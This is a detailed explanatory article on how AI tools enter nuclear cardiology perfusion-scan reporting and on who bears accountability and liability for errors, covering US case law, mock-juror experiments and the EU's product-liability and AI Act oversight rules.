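# Clinical Accountability for AI-Assisted Nuclear Cardiology Reports

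## How a heart perfusion scan is read and where AI enters

Nuclear cardiology uses small amounts of radioactive material, called a tracer, to image blood flow, pumping function and metabolism in the heart. Its main test, myocardial perfusion imaging (MPI), maps blood flow to the heart muscle, usually once under stress and once at rest. Laboratories perform MPI with either single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT) or positron emission tomography (PET). Doctors order it mostly to look for obstructive coronary artery disease (CAD), a narrowing of a heart artery beyond a set threshold. One doctor, the interpreting physician, signs the written report of the results.

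Software has helped with these scans for decades. AI tools can now clean up the images, score them, advise on whether the second half of the scan is needed, and draft the report. A physician may therefore sign off on a result that several programs shaped before anyone looked at it.

A working group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology, addressed this development in a white paper, *Artificial intelligence in nuclear cardiology* (Wiefels, Juárez-Orozco and colleagues, 2026). The paper names "preserving clinical accountability" as an aim but does not define it. Six of the fifteen authors work at the agency in Vienna, and the others work at hospitals and universities in countries including Canada, India, Cuba and the Philippines. They wrote for clinicians and researchers in the field, whose knowledge of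 AI they think has lagged, and gave particular attention to hospitals in poorer countries. They survey the tools and propose an international reference set of scans for training and checking new models.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and answer for its consequences. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and many people can share it. For example, the technologist is responsible for positioning the patient, the physicist for the state of the camera, and the manufacturer for software that works as described. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Human oversight consists of arrangements that let a competent person understand, check, reject or stop an AI system's output.

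The duty to explain a reading, legal liability for harm, and oversight of the AI do not always occur together. Suppose a report calls a healthy man's scan abnormal, and he undergoes an unnecessary invasive test of his heart arteries. The physician who signed the report owes an explanation of the reading even if the man is unhurt and nobody owes him compensation. If the test injures him, a court might find a hospital or a manufacturer liable even if nobody there can explain why the scan looked abnormal. A hospital can also have formal oversight, by requiring a doctor to approve every AI output, without giving that doctor any way to see what the software did.

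### From the referral to the raw images

A 60-year-old man who gets chest pain on the stairs might be referred by his doctor for a perfusion scan to find out whether he has obstructive coronary artery disease (CAD). *Patient centric performance and interpretation of SPECT and SPECT/CT myocardial perfusion imaging* (Abadie, Liga and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the European Association of Cardiovascular Imaging, describes what happens on the day of such a scan.

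The man has had no caffeine for at least 12 hours, because caffeine blocks the drugs used if he cannot exercise hard enough. On the treadmill, his heart rate should reach at least 136 beats a minute, which is 85 percent of his predicted maximum (220 minus his age). At peak stress, a technologist injects the tracer, a compound of technetium-99m. Heart muscle takes up the tracer according to blood flow and retains it, so pictures taken later still show the flow at peak stress. Muscle downstream of a narrowed artery has received less blood, and so less tracer, than the muscle around it.

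A typical SPECT camera has two heads that turn around the chest and collect about 64 views in about 15 minutes. A grid in front of each head blocks more than 95 percent of the incoming gamma rays, because the camera can only locate the source of rays that arrive from the right direction. The image is therefore made from a small number of recorded rays, called counts, and it looks grainier when there are fewer of them. The camera also synchronizes its recording with the electrocardiogram to produce a moving picture of the beating heart and measure the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) expels with each beat.

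The rest scan needs a second injection. If it is given on the same day, it has to be two to three times as strong as the first so that its signal exceeds that of the remaining tracer. If the stress images are normal, the laboratory can skip the rest scan and spare the patient the extra radiation. But this requires someone to interpret the stress images in real time, which Abadie and colleagues concede clinicians may find hard to fit into the working day.

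### False defects

A program reconstructs the views into a three-dimensional image and cuts it into slices along three axes. Before judging the slices, the physician replays the raw views as a film to check for movement and for tracer in the gut or liver close to the heart. Both can cause the scan to show a "defect", an area of reduced uptake, in healthy muscle.

Soft tissue is a common cause of false defects. The body deflects most of the gamma rays that leave the heart, a loss called attenuation. The loss is uneven, so a breast may dim the front wall on the scan, and the diaphragm may dim the lower (inferior) wall. Abadie and colleagues show the scan of a woman whose inferior wall seemed to get too little blood until software corrected for attenuation and the defect vanished completely. The preferred correction uses a CT scan to map the density of the chest, which lets the software estimate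 how many rays from each part of the heart were lost. If there is no CT, the laboratory can scan the patient again lying face down, which shifts some of the tissue.

Movement can also create a false defect, because the reconstruction assumes that the heart stayed in the same place in all the views. If the patient shifted halfway through, the program puts some of the counts in the wrong place, and a gap can appear in a normal wall. CT correction adds another risk. If the patient moves between the perfusion scan and the CT, the density map corrects the wrong tissue. In another case from Abadie and colleagues, a large inferior defect of this kind disappeared once they aligned the two scans.

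When a defect looks the same at stress and at rest, the moving pictures can help show whether it is a scar or muscle that only looks dim behind the diaphragm. Scarred muscle thickens poorly or not at all when the heart contracts, while muscle that only looks dim thickens normally. Normal thickening doesn't rule out reduced blood flow when a defect appears only under stress, because muscle that ran short of blood on the treadmill has usually recovered by the time the camera starts.

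### Scores, polar maps and the signed report

To compare regions, the software flattens the left ventricle into a polar map, a circular display of tracer uptake with the tip of the heart at the center and its base around the rim. A standard scheme divides the map into 17 segments. The physician scores each segment from 0 (normal) to 4 (no uptake), on the stress images and again on the rest images. The man on the treadmill might come out like this:

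| Segment | Stress | Rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid anterior | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Apical anterior | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Apex | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The other 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 7 | 1 | 6 |

The 7 is his summed stress score (SSS). The 1 is the summed rest score, and the 6, the summed difference score, represents muscle that gets too little blood only under stress. Abadie and colleagues classify an SSS of up to 3 as normal or equivocal, 4 to 8 as mild, 9 to 12 as moderate and anything higher as severe. The highest possible score is 17 × 4 = 68, so an SSS of 7 corresponds to 7/68, or about 10 percent of the ventricle.

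The total perfusion deficit (TPD) is a software measure of much the same thing. The program compares each point of the polar map with a stored set of normal scans, weights each point below the normal limit by how far it falls short, and expresses the total as a percentage of the worst possible result, a ventricle with no uptake. As a simplified example, if 20 percent of the map is abnormal and the shortfall there averages half the maximum, the TPD is 0.20 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

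The two figures agree here, but they can differ. For *Long-Term Prognostic Value of Automated Measurements in Nuclear Cardiology*, two experienced observers gave a score of 0 to regions whose low counts they attributed to attenuation. An SSS therefore already includes a judgment about what is artifact, while TPD only compares the scan with normal scans. A man with a high diaphragm could have an SSS of 0 and a TPD of 6 percent without anyone having made a mistake, and a physician who can say why the two differ is giving the kind of explanation that accountability requires. Human scores can also vary between readers. The same two observers disagreed on 18 scans and needed a third to help settle them.

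A good reader also uses much more than the polar map. In *Automated SPECT analysis compared with expert visual scoring*, the expert, who had over 30 years of experience, could consult the raw views, the moving pictures, and the images with and without attenuation correction. Even with this information, readers still miss some disease. SPECT shows each region relative to the best-supplied one, so if all three main arteries are badly narrowed, the whole heart may look uniform and be mistaken for normal. Readers then depend on indirect signs, such as a ventricle that is larger after stress than at rest.

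Ideally, the physician forms a first impression of the scan knowing little more than the patient's sex, height and weight. The physician then reviews the symptoms, the electrocardiogram and any earlier scans, and as a rule lets this information change the interpretation by no more than one grade, for example from "probably abnormal" to "abnormal". Finally, the physician signs a report that gives the location, size and severity of any defect, whether it improves at rest, and the ejection fraction.

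### Where AI acts, and what remains to check

An AI tool can act at several points along this path, and where it acts largely determines what evidence the physician has left to check its output against.

The first AI tools in the process alter the image itself. A denoising network learns to turn a grainy, low-count image into one resembling a high-count image, so that the laboratory can inject less tracer or scan for less time. One such product, TruClear AI, received clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 30 December 2025 for scans from one make of heart camera. The clearance documents, which the consultancy Innolitics (2025) reproduces, describe the workstation software around it as performing no automated diagnosis. That is accurate, but the module can still influence the diagnosis, because the slices, the polar map, the SSS and the TPD may all derive from the altered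 image. If the network smooths away a small but real defect, the physician will see normal perfusion and the TPD will be normal too, so each will wrongly appear to confirm the other.

An obvious safeguard is to keep the original image available. Veritas.AI, a noise-reduction option that Innolitics also lists, leaves the raw data unchanged and produces a second, enhanced image, so a reader can compare the two. This comparison is less useful if the laboratory has cut the dose because it relies on the software, since the original image is then poor and there is no full-count scan to check against. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Singhal, Bowyer-Howell and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which only 80 percent of the images restored from a quarter of the usual dose were clinically acceptable.

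AI can also correct attenuation without a CT. Developers train a network on pairs of uncorrected and CT-corrected images from the same patients until it can estimate the corrected image from the uncorrected one. TruCorr, which the FDA cleared in August 2021, works directly from the uncorrected image, and the usual CT method remains available on the same workstation, according to documents at Innolitics (2021). With a CT, the physician can overlay the two scans to check whether they line up. Without one, the physician has no anatomy to compare and must rely on the uncorrected image and the thickening of the heart wall. If a fixed defect disappears on correction and the muscle thickens normally, the defect was probably attenuation. If it disappears but the muscle barely moves, something is wrong, and the physician should find out what before accepting the corrected image.

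Wiefels and colleagues describe a network that corrected for motion by realigning the successive frames of a dynamic PET study, which improved the measurement of blood flow. The physician can replay the uncorrected frames. With technetium tracers, the laboratory can also repeat the scan, because the tracer stays in place.

A second group of tools scores or classifies the scan without altering the image. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Cardiology* (Sciagrà, Valente and Dominietto, 2025) traces this approach to 1992, when Fujita and coworkers trained a neural network on 58 polar maps and tested it on 16 more. It did slightly better than an inexperienced reader and worse than an experienced one. Current models are far larger, but many still work from the same flattened maps. *Artificial intelligence-powered coronary artery disease diagnosis from SPECT myocardial perfusion imaging* used stress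 and rest polar maps that were exported, converted to gray-scale and each scaled to its own brightest point. Such images don't show the absolute level of blood flow, and they leave out the film of raw views in which a reader could spot patient movement.

The physician, on the other hand, has all of this, and can score the scan without the tool. That makes classifiers easier to check than denoisers. Some of them also mark where on the heart the suspected disease lies. Sciagrà and colleagues describe a model by Otaki and coworkers that highlights the region behind its result on the polar map and gives a probability of disease in the 17-segment format. A reader can go to that region in the slices and see whether there is anything there. The highlight may expose a model that has reacted to the gut or the diaphragm, though a plausible highlight does not make the diagnosis right. (Whether people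 do look critically, once a machine has given its answer, is the problem of automation bias.)

Stress-first scanning is awkward because someone must judge the stress images before deciding whether a rest scan is needed. AI tools remove this delay by judging the images at once. Singhal and colleagues report that stress-only imaging can lower the patient's radiation dose by 60 percent. A physician can still review the stress images afterwards, but if the rest scan was skipped, there is no summed difference score, and the physician cannot tell an old scar from muscle that gets too little blood only under stress without calling the patient back. For this kind of tool, a check before the patient goes home is therefore worth much more than a careful one the next morning.

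The last group of tools drafts text. Older systems use fixed rules to turn segment scores into sentences. If a sentence is wrong, either the scores or the rule must be wrong, and someone can find out which. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, writes more fluently and can also look for gaps and contradictions in a finished report, but Wiefels and colleagues warn that it may invent findings and needs very careful oversight. The physician has to compare the draft with the images and the scores, even though a draft is in principle very easy to check because all of its text is visible. A draft that reads well can still be wrong about which wall has the defect.

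### What is in use in 2026

Programs that draw polar maps and calculate TPD have been part of routine reading for years, and most rely little on recent AI. Newer tools are used less consistently.

Attenuation correction is the furthest along, and Wiefels and colleagues describe it as entering clinical use, especially in places without a combined SPECT/CT scanner. They describe AI-based reconstruction as mainly in research or early adoption, and motion correction as in multicenter validation. They say denoising is not yet standard practice because it faces regulatory hurdles and needs broader validation. The clearance of TruClear AI has since removed the regulatory hurdle for one product in one country. It does less to meet the need for broader validation, because the manufacturer's final test covered 24 patients. Clearance also applies only to a specific purpose. The denoiser in Innolitics'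 *Clarify DL* (2025) has FDA clearance for bone scans, and that clearance does not extend to heart scans.

Reviewers differ in tone on AI tools that classify scans. Wiefels and colleagues write that AI models now match or exceed experts. Sciagrà and colleagues, looking at much the same literature, find that even with large patient registries, the gain over traditional methods such as TPD has been quite limited, and they still expect AI to become important only in the future. Their view fits better with how little these tools have changed daily work so far. In March 2026, Singhal and colleagues called clinical use of AI across heart imaging "still largely emerging". Automated decisions about the rest scan are less advanced, though the IAEA group thinks they could become standard.

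LLM drafting is the hardest use to classify as current or emerging. After a July 2026 webinar, the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology (ASNC, 2026) listed it with faster reconstruction, attenuation correction and better diagnosis as "current and emerging applications", without saying which were current. Its experts named validation, regulation, reimbursement and clinician oversight as unresolved practical problems. Clearance letters and webinars do not show how many laboratories use a tool, so it would be premature to call any of the newer tools routine across the field.

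## Who is liable when an AI-assisted report is wrong

Regulatory clearance lets a company sell a tool, but it doesn't settle who is liable when the tool contributes to a wrong report. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) notes the lack of real negligence cases involving medical AI. With little case law to draw on, lawyers still reason from older rules about careless doctors, careless hospitals and defective products. Those rules vary between countries and, within the United States, between states.

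### One missed narrowing, three defendants

Suppose a 62-year-old woman with chest pain has a SPECT scan at a hospital that has halved its tracer doses because it owns an AI denoiser. The stress images show slightly reduced uptake in the front wall of the heart. An AI classifier puts the probability of obstructive CAD at 6 percent. The physician attributes the reduced uptake to breast attenuation and signs a report describing the scan as normal. Four months later the woman has a heart attack, and angiography shows a tight narrowing in the artery that supplies the front wall.

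Her most obvious claim is against the physician, for negligence. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, which deals with Romanian practice, says a radiologist is liable when there is harm to the patient, fault, and a clear causal link between the radiologist's work and the harm. Common-law countries such as the United States also require a duty of care, which a physician who signs a patient's report plainly owes her. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that, to decide fault, American courts traditionally ask whether the doctor used the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

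A wrong report doesn't prove fault, because SPECT misses some disease even when the reader is careful. The patient would need an expert witness to identify something a careful reader would have caught. For example, if the front wall looked normal on the rest images, breast tissue is a poor explanation for a defect on the stress images, since the breast was there for both scans. The classifier's 6 percent is not a defense on its own. It may help the physician if colleagues would reasonably have given it some weight, but may hurt if the physician looked at nothing else.

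The patient has to prove causation whomever she sues, and this could be harder than proving fault. Many courts ask whether correct care would, more likely than not, have prevented the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a correct report would have led to treatment that cut the risk of a heart attack over those four months from 10 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000. Treatment would then have prevented only 3 of every 10 such attacks, so she could not show that it would probably have prevented hers. She could show this if treatment would have cut the risk to 4 in 1,000, because it would then have prevented 6 of every 10. Some US states relax this rule by letting patients sue for the lost chance of avoiding the harm.

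She could hold the hospital liable in two ways. One is to prove that an employee, such as the physician or the technologist, was negligent on the job, which makes the hospital liable even if its managers did nothing wrong. This can fail if the physician is an independent contractor, as many American specialists are. The other is to prove that the hospital itself failed to take reasonable care in choosing, testing or running its tools, and that this led to the missed narrowing. Drabiak (2022), in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, calls this corporate liability and treats it separately from malpractice. For example, the hospital may have used the denoiser with a make of camera the product wasn't cleared for, or halved the dose without checking whether small defects still showed up in the images. She would then need evidence that a full-dose scan would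 have shown the defect clearly enough to change the report.

She would argue that the manufacturer's software was defective. The Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a US federal appeals court ruling about hospital software, sets out Virginia's test. The claimant must show that the product was unreasonably dangerous for a foreseeable use, that the danger existed when the product left the manufacturer, and that it caused the injury. Faulty manufacture, faulty design or a missing warning can make a product unreasonably dangerous. One missed narrowing would not be enough, since every classifier misses some. She would want proof that the denoiser regularly erases small front-wall defects in low-count scans, and that either this breaches a recognized standard or the company knew and did not warn its customers. Most of that evidence would be in the company's test files.

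In the United States, a preliminary question is whether software is a "product". Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), a law firm's briefing, reports that most US decisions so far suggest it is not, though the firm reads *Lowe* as a sign that the matter is far from settled. The answer matters most in states with strict product liability, under which a claimant need not prove that the maker was careless. If software is not a product in those states, the claimant must prove negligence.

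### The IAEA group's position and the case it cites

According to Wiefels and colleagues, an IAEA working group, physicians keep primary responsibility for a diagnosis even when they rely on AI, and must check its output against the raw data and other clinical information. A physician risks a malpractice claim by accepting the output unchecked, or by rejecting it without a sound clinical reason if the patient comes to harm. Following AI advice that agrees with established guidelines typically lowers the risk. The group also sees a growing legal expectation that physicians will use validated AI, and warns that failing to adopt it may itself be negligent.

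The paper cites only *Lowe v. Cerner*, a strange choice, to support its statement that courts "globally" have upheld the physician's duty to exercise independent judgment.

In April 2016 a surgeon in Virginia removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea. She wanted his blood oxygen monitored continuously overnight, and at 4:34 p.m. she entered the order in software made by Cerner, choosing "daily" and "once" from the menus. She did not know that "once" triggered a default start time of 10:00 the next morning, which the hospital had set up to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change that display. The 10:00 start time appeared on a second screen, but was visible only after scrolling to the bottom of a list of 30 orders. She signed all 30 together. At about 10:30 the next morning she found Taylor unresponsive,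 with brain damage that left him unable to walk.

His grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge dismissed the claim, partly because her experts had not ruled out the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital as causes. The Fourth Circuit reversed the dismissal by two votes to one and sent the case back for trial. The majority wrote that an injury can have several legal causes under Virginia law, and that everyone whose negligence contributed is liable for it. To avoid liability because of someone else's negligence, Cerner would have to prove that it had entirely displaced Cerner's own. The software's federal certification for safety-enhanced design did not defeat the claim, because the experts had relied on separate industry standards for usability. The majority also noted that a physician elsewhere had complained to Cerner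 in 2009 about an order that the software moved to the following morning.

*Lowe* did not involve AI, and nobody asked the court to rule on how far a physician must exercise independent judgment. It is a single American decision. It is unpublished, so it does not bind even later courts in the same circuit, and it decided only that a jury should hear the claim. *Lowe* therefore does not support the IAEA group's sentence, though the sentence may well be true. Judge Wilkinson's dissent comes closest to supporting it. He called it a "many hands" case and blamed the surgeon, who missed a start time that was correctly displayed, and staff who missed a check of Taylor's vital signs. He noted that the hospital had used the software for six years without mishap.

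The majority's reasoning bears on whether a physician's signature clears the software company of liability, which the IAEA group does not address. In *Lowe*, the signature did not clear the company. A physician who signs an AI-drafted report with one wrong line near the bottom is in much the same position as the surgeon. The error was visible, and she may have been negligent to miss it, but a jury could also find that the company built a screen on which people would predictably miss it.

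Other sources support the group's general claim about physicians better than its own citation does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, finds that traditional legal doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians, but that AI complicates this because clinicians and software now share decisions. Claims have tended to fall on physicians, so "primary" responsibility is a fair description, but it should not be read as "sole" responsibility.

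It is reasonable to require a physician to check AI output against the raw data when she has that data, as she does for a classifier's score or a drafted sentence. But a half-dose scan has no full-count original, so a court could hardly find that a careful physician would have looked at one. The court would then naturally look to the hospital that cut the dose.

Following the AI and overriding it both carry risk, but in a clear case the physician can justify the choice. If the physician examines the region a classifier has highlighted, finds tracer in the gut beside it and records that as the reason for an override, they have done what the group asks. Borderline scans are harder, because careful readers might give the same scan a summed stress score (SSS) of either 3 or 4. If the physician calls such a scan normal after the AI flagged it as abnormal, and the patient later has a heart attack,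 the AI result will look in hindsight like a warning that the physician ignored.

The group is looking well ahead when it considers failure to use AI. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) examine the same issue in *Beyond Automation*, where they call it "professional exigibility". They ask when a validated tool is established, accessible and clinically integrated enough that professionals can reasonably be expected to consider it, and they stress that the answer depends on the jurisdiction. Software that calculates TPD arguably meets those conditions in many laboratories, but AI denoising and automated decisions about the rest scan are still far from meeting them. Even when a tool meets the conditions, a duty to consider it is much weaker than a duty to follow its recommendations.

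### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analyzed answers from the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

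Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German academic hospitals. They included the physicians because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case, where American courts leave the decision to a jury. The average ratings were as follows (the published text gives one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07):

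| AI advice and physician's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

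In the 2020 column, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points both for physicians who gave the standard dose (5.77 − 4.55) and for those who gave the nonstandard dose (5.09 − 3.87). Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI had advised it. Participants therefore seem to have weighed the two factors separately, and to have cared almost twice as much about agreement with the AI as about whether the treatment was standard.

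The same subtraction for the later US sample gives 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 for standard care. The pattern was the same, but the effect of agreement was only about a third as large as in the first study. Some of that drop may be due to exclusions, since the second study excluded nearly half of its US participants and the first about a third. German physicians gave a physician who accepted the AI's advice about 6 points whatever the dose, so the participants most like court experts did not rate the physician lower for following unorthodox AI advice.

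These experiments are about choosing a drug dose, which is quite different from reading a scan. A perfusion scan has no "standard" answer for the physician to fall back on when the AI disagrees. Two radiology experiments by a group that includes Michael Bernstein of Brown University are a closer comparison.

In the first, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI tool had missed it too, they sided with the patient half the time, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They did so a third of the time when the researchers also told them the tool's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. However, Bernstein says a radiologist may face an "AI penalty" for missing a bleed that the AI caught.

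The second experiment tested whether the order of work changes that penalty. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* had 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleed worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (75 percent) after the single read and in 74 of 140 (53 percent) after the double read (p = 0.0002).

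Accounts of this study vary in accuracy. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient after a single read, but the figure calculated from the counts is about 41 percent. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* says jurors punished doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI finding, but the radiologist in the case they considered had overruled the AI. The article also compares the 53 percent with 56.3 percent for a radiologist who used no AI. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the 56.3 percent appears to come from the 2025 experiment, and the 2026 experiment had no group without AI.

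If these results carried over to the woman with the missed narrowing, her chances in court would depend heavily on the classifier's output, which has little to do with how carefully the physician looked. The classifier agreed that her scan was probably normal, so perhaps half of jurors would side with her, and fewer if they heard how often the tool's all-clears are wrong. If it had flagged the front wall and the physician had read the slices in the same way, the share would be closer to three in four. Jurors have some reason to treat the cases differently, because overruling a correct warning is evidence of carelessness in a way that missing something unprompted is not. But the jurors already knew that the warning was correct, and the radiologist didn't. A tool that flags many healthy scans gives a physician good reason to overrule it often, and the correct overrides don't end up in court.

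The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to agree with the AI whenever it flags something, but in nuclear cardiology that would send more healthy people for invasive angiography. An initial read is a less harmful way to protect against liability, although the experiment tested only whether it leads to more favorable verdicts, not whether it improves readings. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a double read helps a radiologist when the AI has missed the disease too.

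Experiments with hypothetical jurors cannot show how a real trial would end, because participants read a short story with no opposing experts or cross-examination. Tobia and colleagues add that most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, though predictions of what a jury would do still influence the settlement. The stories also assumed that the patient was harmed, so the answers don't measure how often each way of working hurts patients. A physician who accepts bad AI advice may look reasonable and still injure more people than one who rejects it. The radiology experiment made the radiologist the only defendant, so participants could not blame the hospital or the software company. Nobody has yet run such an experiment with a heart scan, where causation is often harder to establish than when a drug worsens a bleed within hours.

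### The European Union's new product rules

European law will soon make one of the three claims, product liability, much easier. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces does not mention software, but the new one expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a hospital's workstation or in the cloud. The American argument about what counts as a product therefore largely disappears in Europe.

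Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if it refuses they must presume a defect. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. Makers remain liable for defects they introduce through later updates, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

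This could make it much easier for the woman in the example to get the denoiser's test files. It would not help her if the hospital's copy of the denoiser predates the cutoff. The old rules still apply to products that were already on the market, although a substantial modification can bring a product under the new rules. She would also still have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a tool with a published miss rate may be as safe as its maker promised. A company can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defense.

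The directive doesn't change the law on negligence by physicians and hospitals, which remains a national matter. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have eased fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes the two proposals as working together with the EU AI Act. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on it, and did so later that year. EU law will therefore help patients prove a case against a manufacturer, but not against a hospital that misused the manufacturer's product.

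### Blame without control

Many physicians would object that they are being asked to take the blame for the companies that make the AI. The interpreting physician did not choose the training data, cannot inspect the model and often had no say in buying it. Yet she signs the report, and evidence about her conduct is easier to find than evidence about the model, which the developer holds. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that AI's opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error. A patient's lawyer who has to choose whom to sue will prefer the defendant whose mistake is easiest to explain. If patients reliably sue only the physician, the company also has less reason to fix the tool.

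*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review covering the UK and Ireland, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. Suing a developer is also expensive. In *Lowe*, the claimant needed seven experts and the two sides went through some 32,000 pages of documents before the case was even allowed to go to trial. A claim is harder still when several companies are involved. Drabiak notes that several developers, working in different places, may each build a component of one AI product. In a heart laboratory, the denoiser, the polar map and the classifier can also come from different vendors, each of which could blame the others.

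Physicians have always relied on equipment they can't inspect, which is a good argument for holding them responsible for reports that use a classifier but a weaker one for reports that use a denoiser. Few physicians could explain the code that reconstructs a SPECT image, and nobody thinks it unfair that they sign the report. Negligence law also requires only that a physician act reasonably, so she does not have to guarantee the tool. But a camera tends to fail in ways that physicists know how to test for, whereas a denoiser's error may affect one patient's scan and leave no visible trace. Tambone and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and real independence, not just a human's formal presence. By that standard, a physician who can see only the altered image is not really overseeing the denoiser, and it seems wrong to treat her as its last safeguard.

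Another reply is that holding companies liable can also do harm. Judge Wilkinson warned in his dissent that fear of lawsuits can keep products that would have made patients safer off the market. He also thought that sympathy for a badly injured man might lead a jury to punish a company that had done nothing wrong. These serious concerns are a reason to require good evidence of a defect, but they don't explain why the physician should pay when that evidence exists.

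Radiologists are divided on liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome from AI, and another 41 percent favored sharing it with the manufacturer. Virginia already allows responsibility to be shared after the event, because everyone whose negligence contributed is liable, provided that the patient or one of the defendants brings the manufacturer into the case. A hospital can arrange sharing in advance by requiring the vendor to agree by contract to cover losses that its software causes, but this would protect the physician only if the contract names her or the hospital covers her. A no-fault fund, financed by a levy on vendors and hospitals, would compensate patients without having to establish who was at fault. However, it would give everyone less reason to be careful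 unless vendors and hospitals with worse records of harm paid more.

It would be sensible to divide liability according to who could have caught the error. In the woman's case, suppose the defect was visible on the stress slices and absent at rest, and the physician dismissed it because the classifier's output was 6 percent. The physician is then mostly to blame, even if a claim against the software company would be easier. Now suppose instead that the denoiser had faded a severe defect into the slight dimness the physician saw. She could not have recovered the defect from the altered slices, however carefully she read them, so the hospital that halved the dose and the company that sold the denoiser should bear most of the liability. The physician would still owe the patient an explanation, including that the hospital never recorded a full-dose scan.

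## What human oversight regulators and medical societies ask for

Oversight rules apply when a company builds the tool and when a physician reads the scan, before courts divide the blame for any harm to a patient. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It requires companies to make medical AI that people can oversee, and hospitals to assign competent people to oversee it. These duties will not apply to heart-scan software until August 2028, and products already on sale by then may be exempt for much longer. In the United States, federal law mostly controls the uses for which a company may sell its software. Professional societies offer nonbinding advice on the physician's role.

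### What the company must build

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this includes the vast majority of AI medical devices, so a classifier or denoiser sold as a separate product will almost always be high-risk.

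A denoiser included in a camera's software is a less obvious case. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, excludes AI that serves only purposes such as "performance optimisation" from the definition of a safety component. A denoiser should not qualify for this exclusion, even if the camera maker describes it that way, because the amendment still counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. If a denoiser erases a defect from an image, a sick patient could be sent home untreated.

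The Act calls the company the provider and the hospital the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web page with the law as amended to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to design the system, including its screens, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the risk, the tool's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the software, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or both.

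The article also lists what the overseer must be able to do. The list fits a classifier much better than a denoiser:

| The overseer must be able to | With a classifier | With a denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits and notice malfunctions | Learn its miss rate and watch for odd scores | Learn how often it removes small defects, since a faulty image may look normal |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily | Treat the score as advice | Remember that the image itself is partly the tool's work |
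| Interpret the output correctly | Examine the region it highlights | Compare the image with the original |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Sign a different conclusion | Read the original, if it has enough counts |
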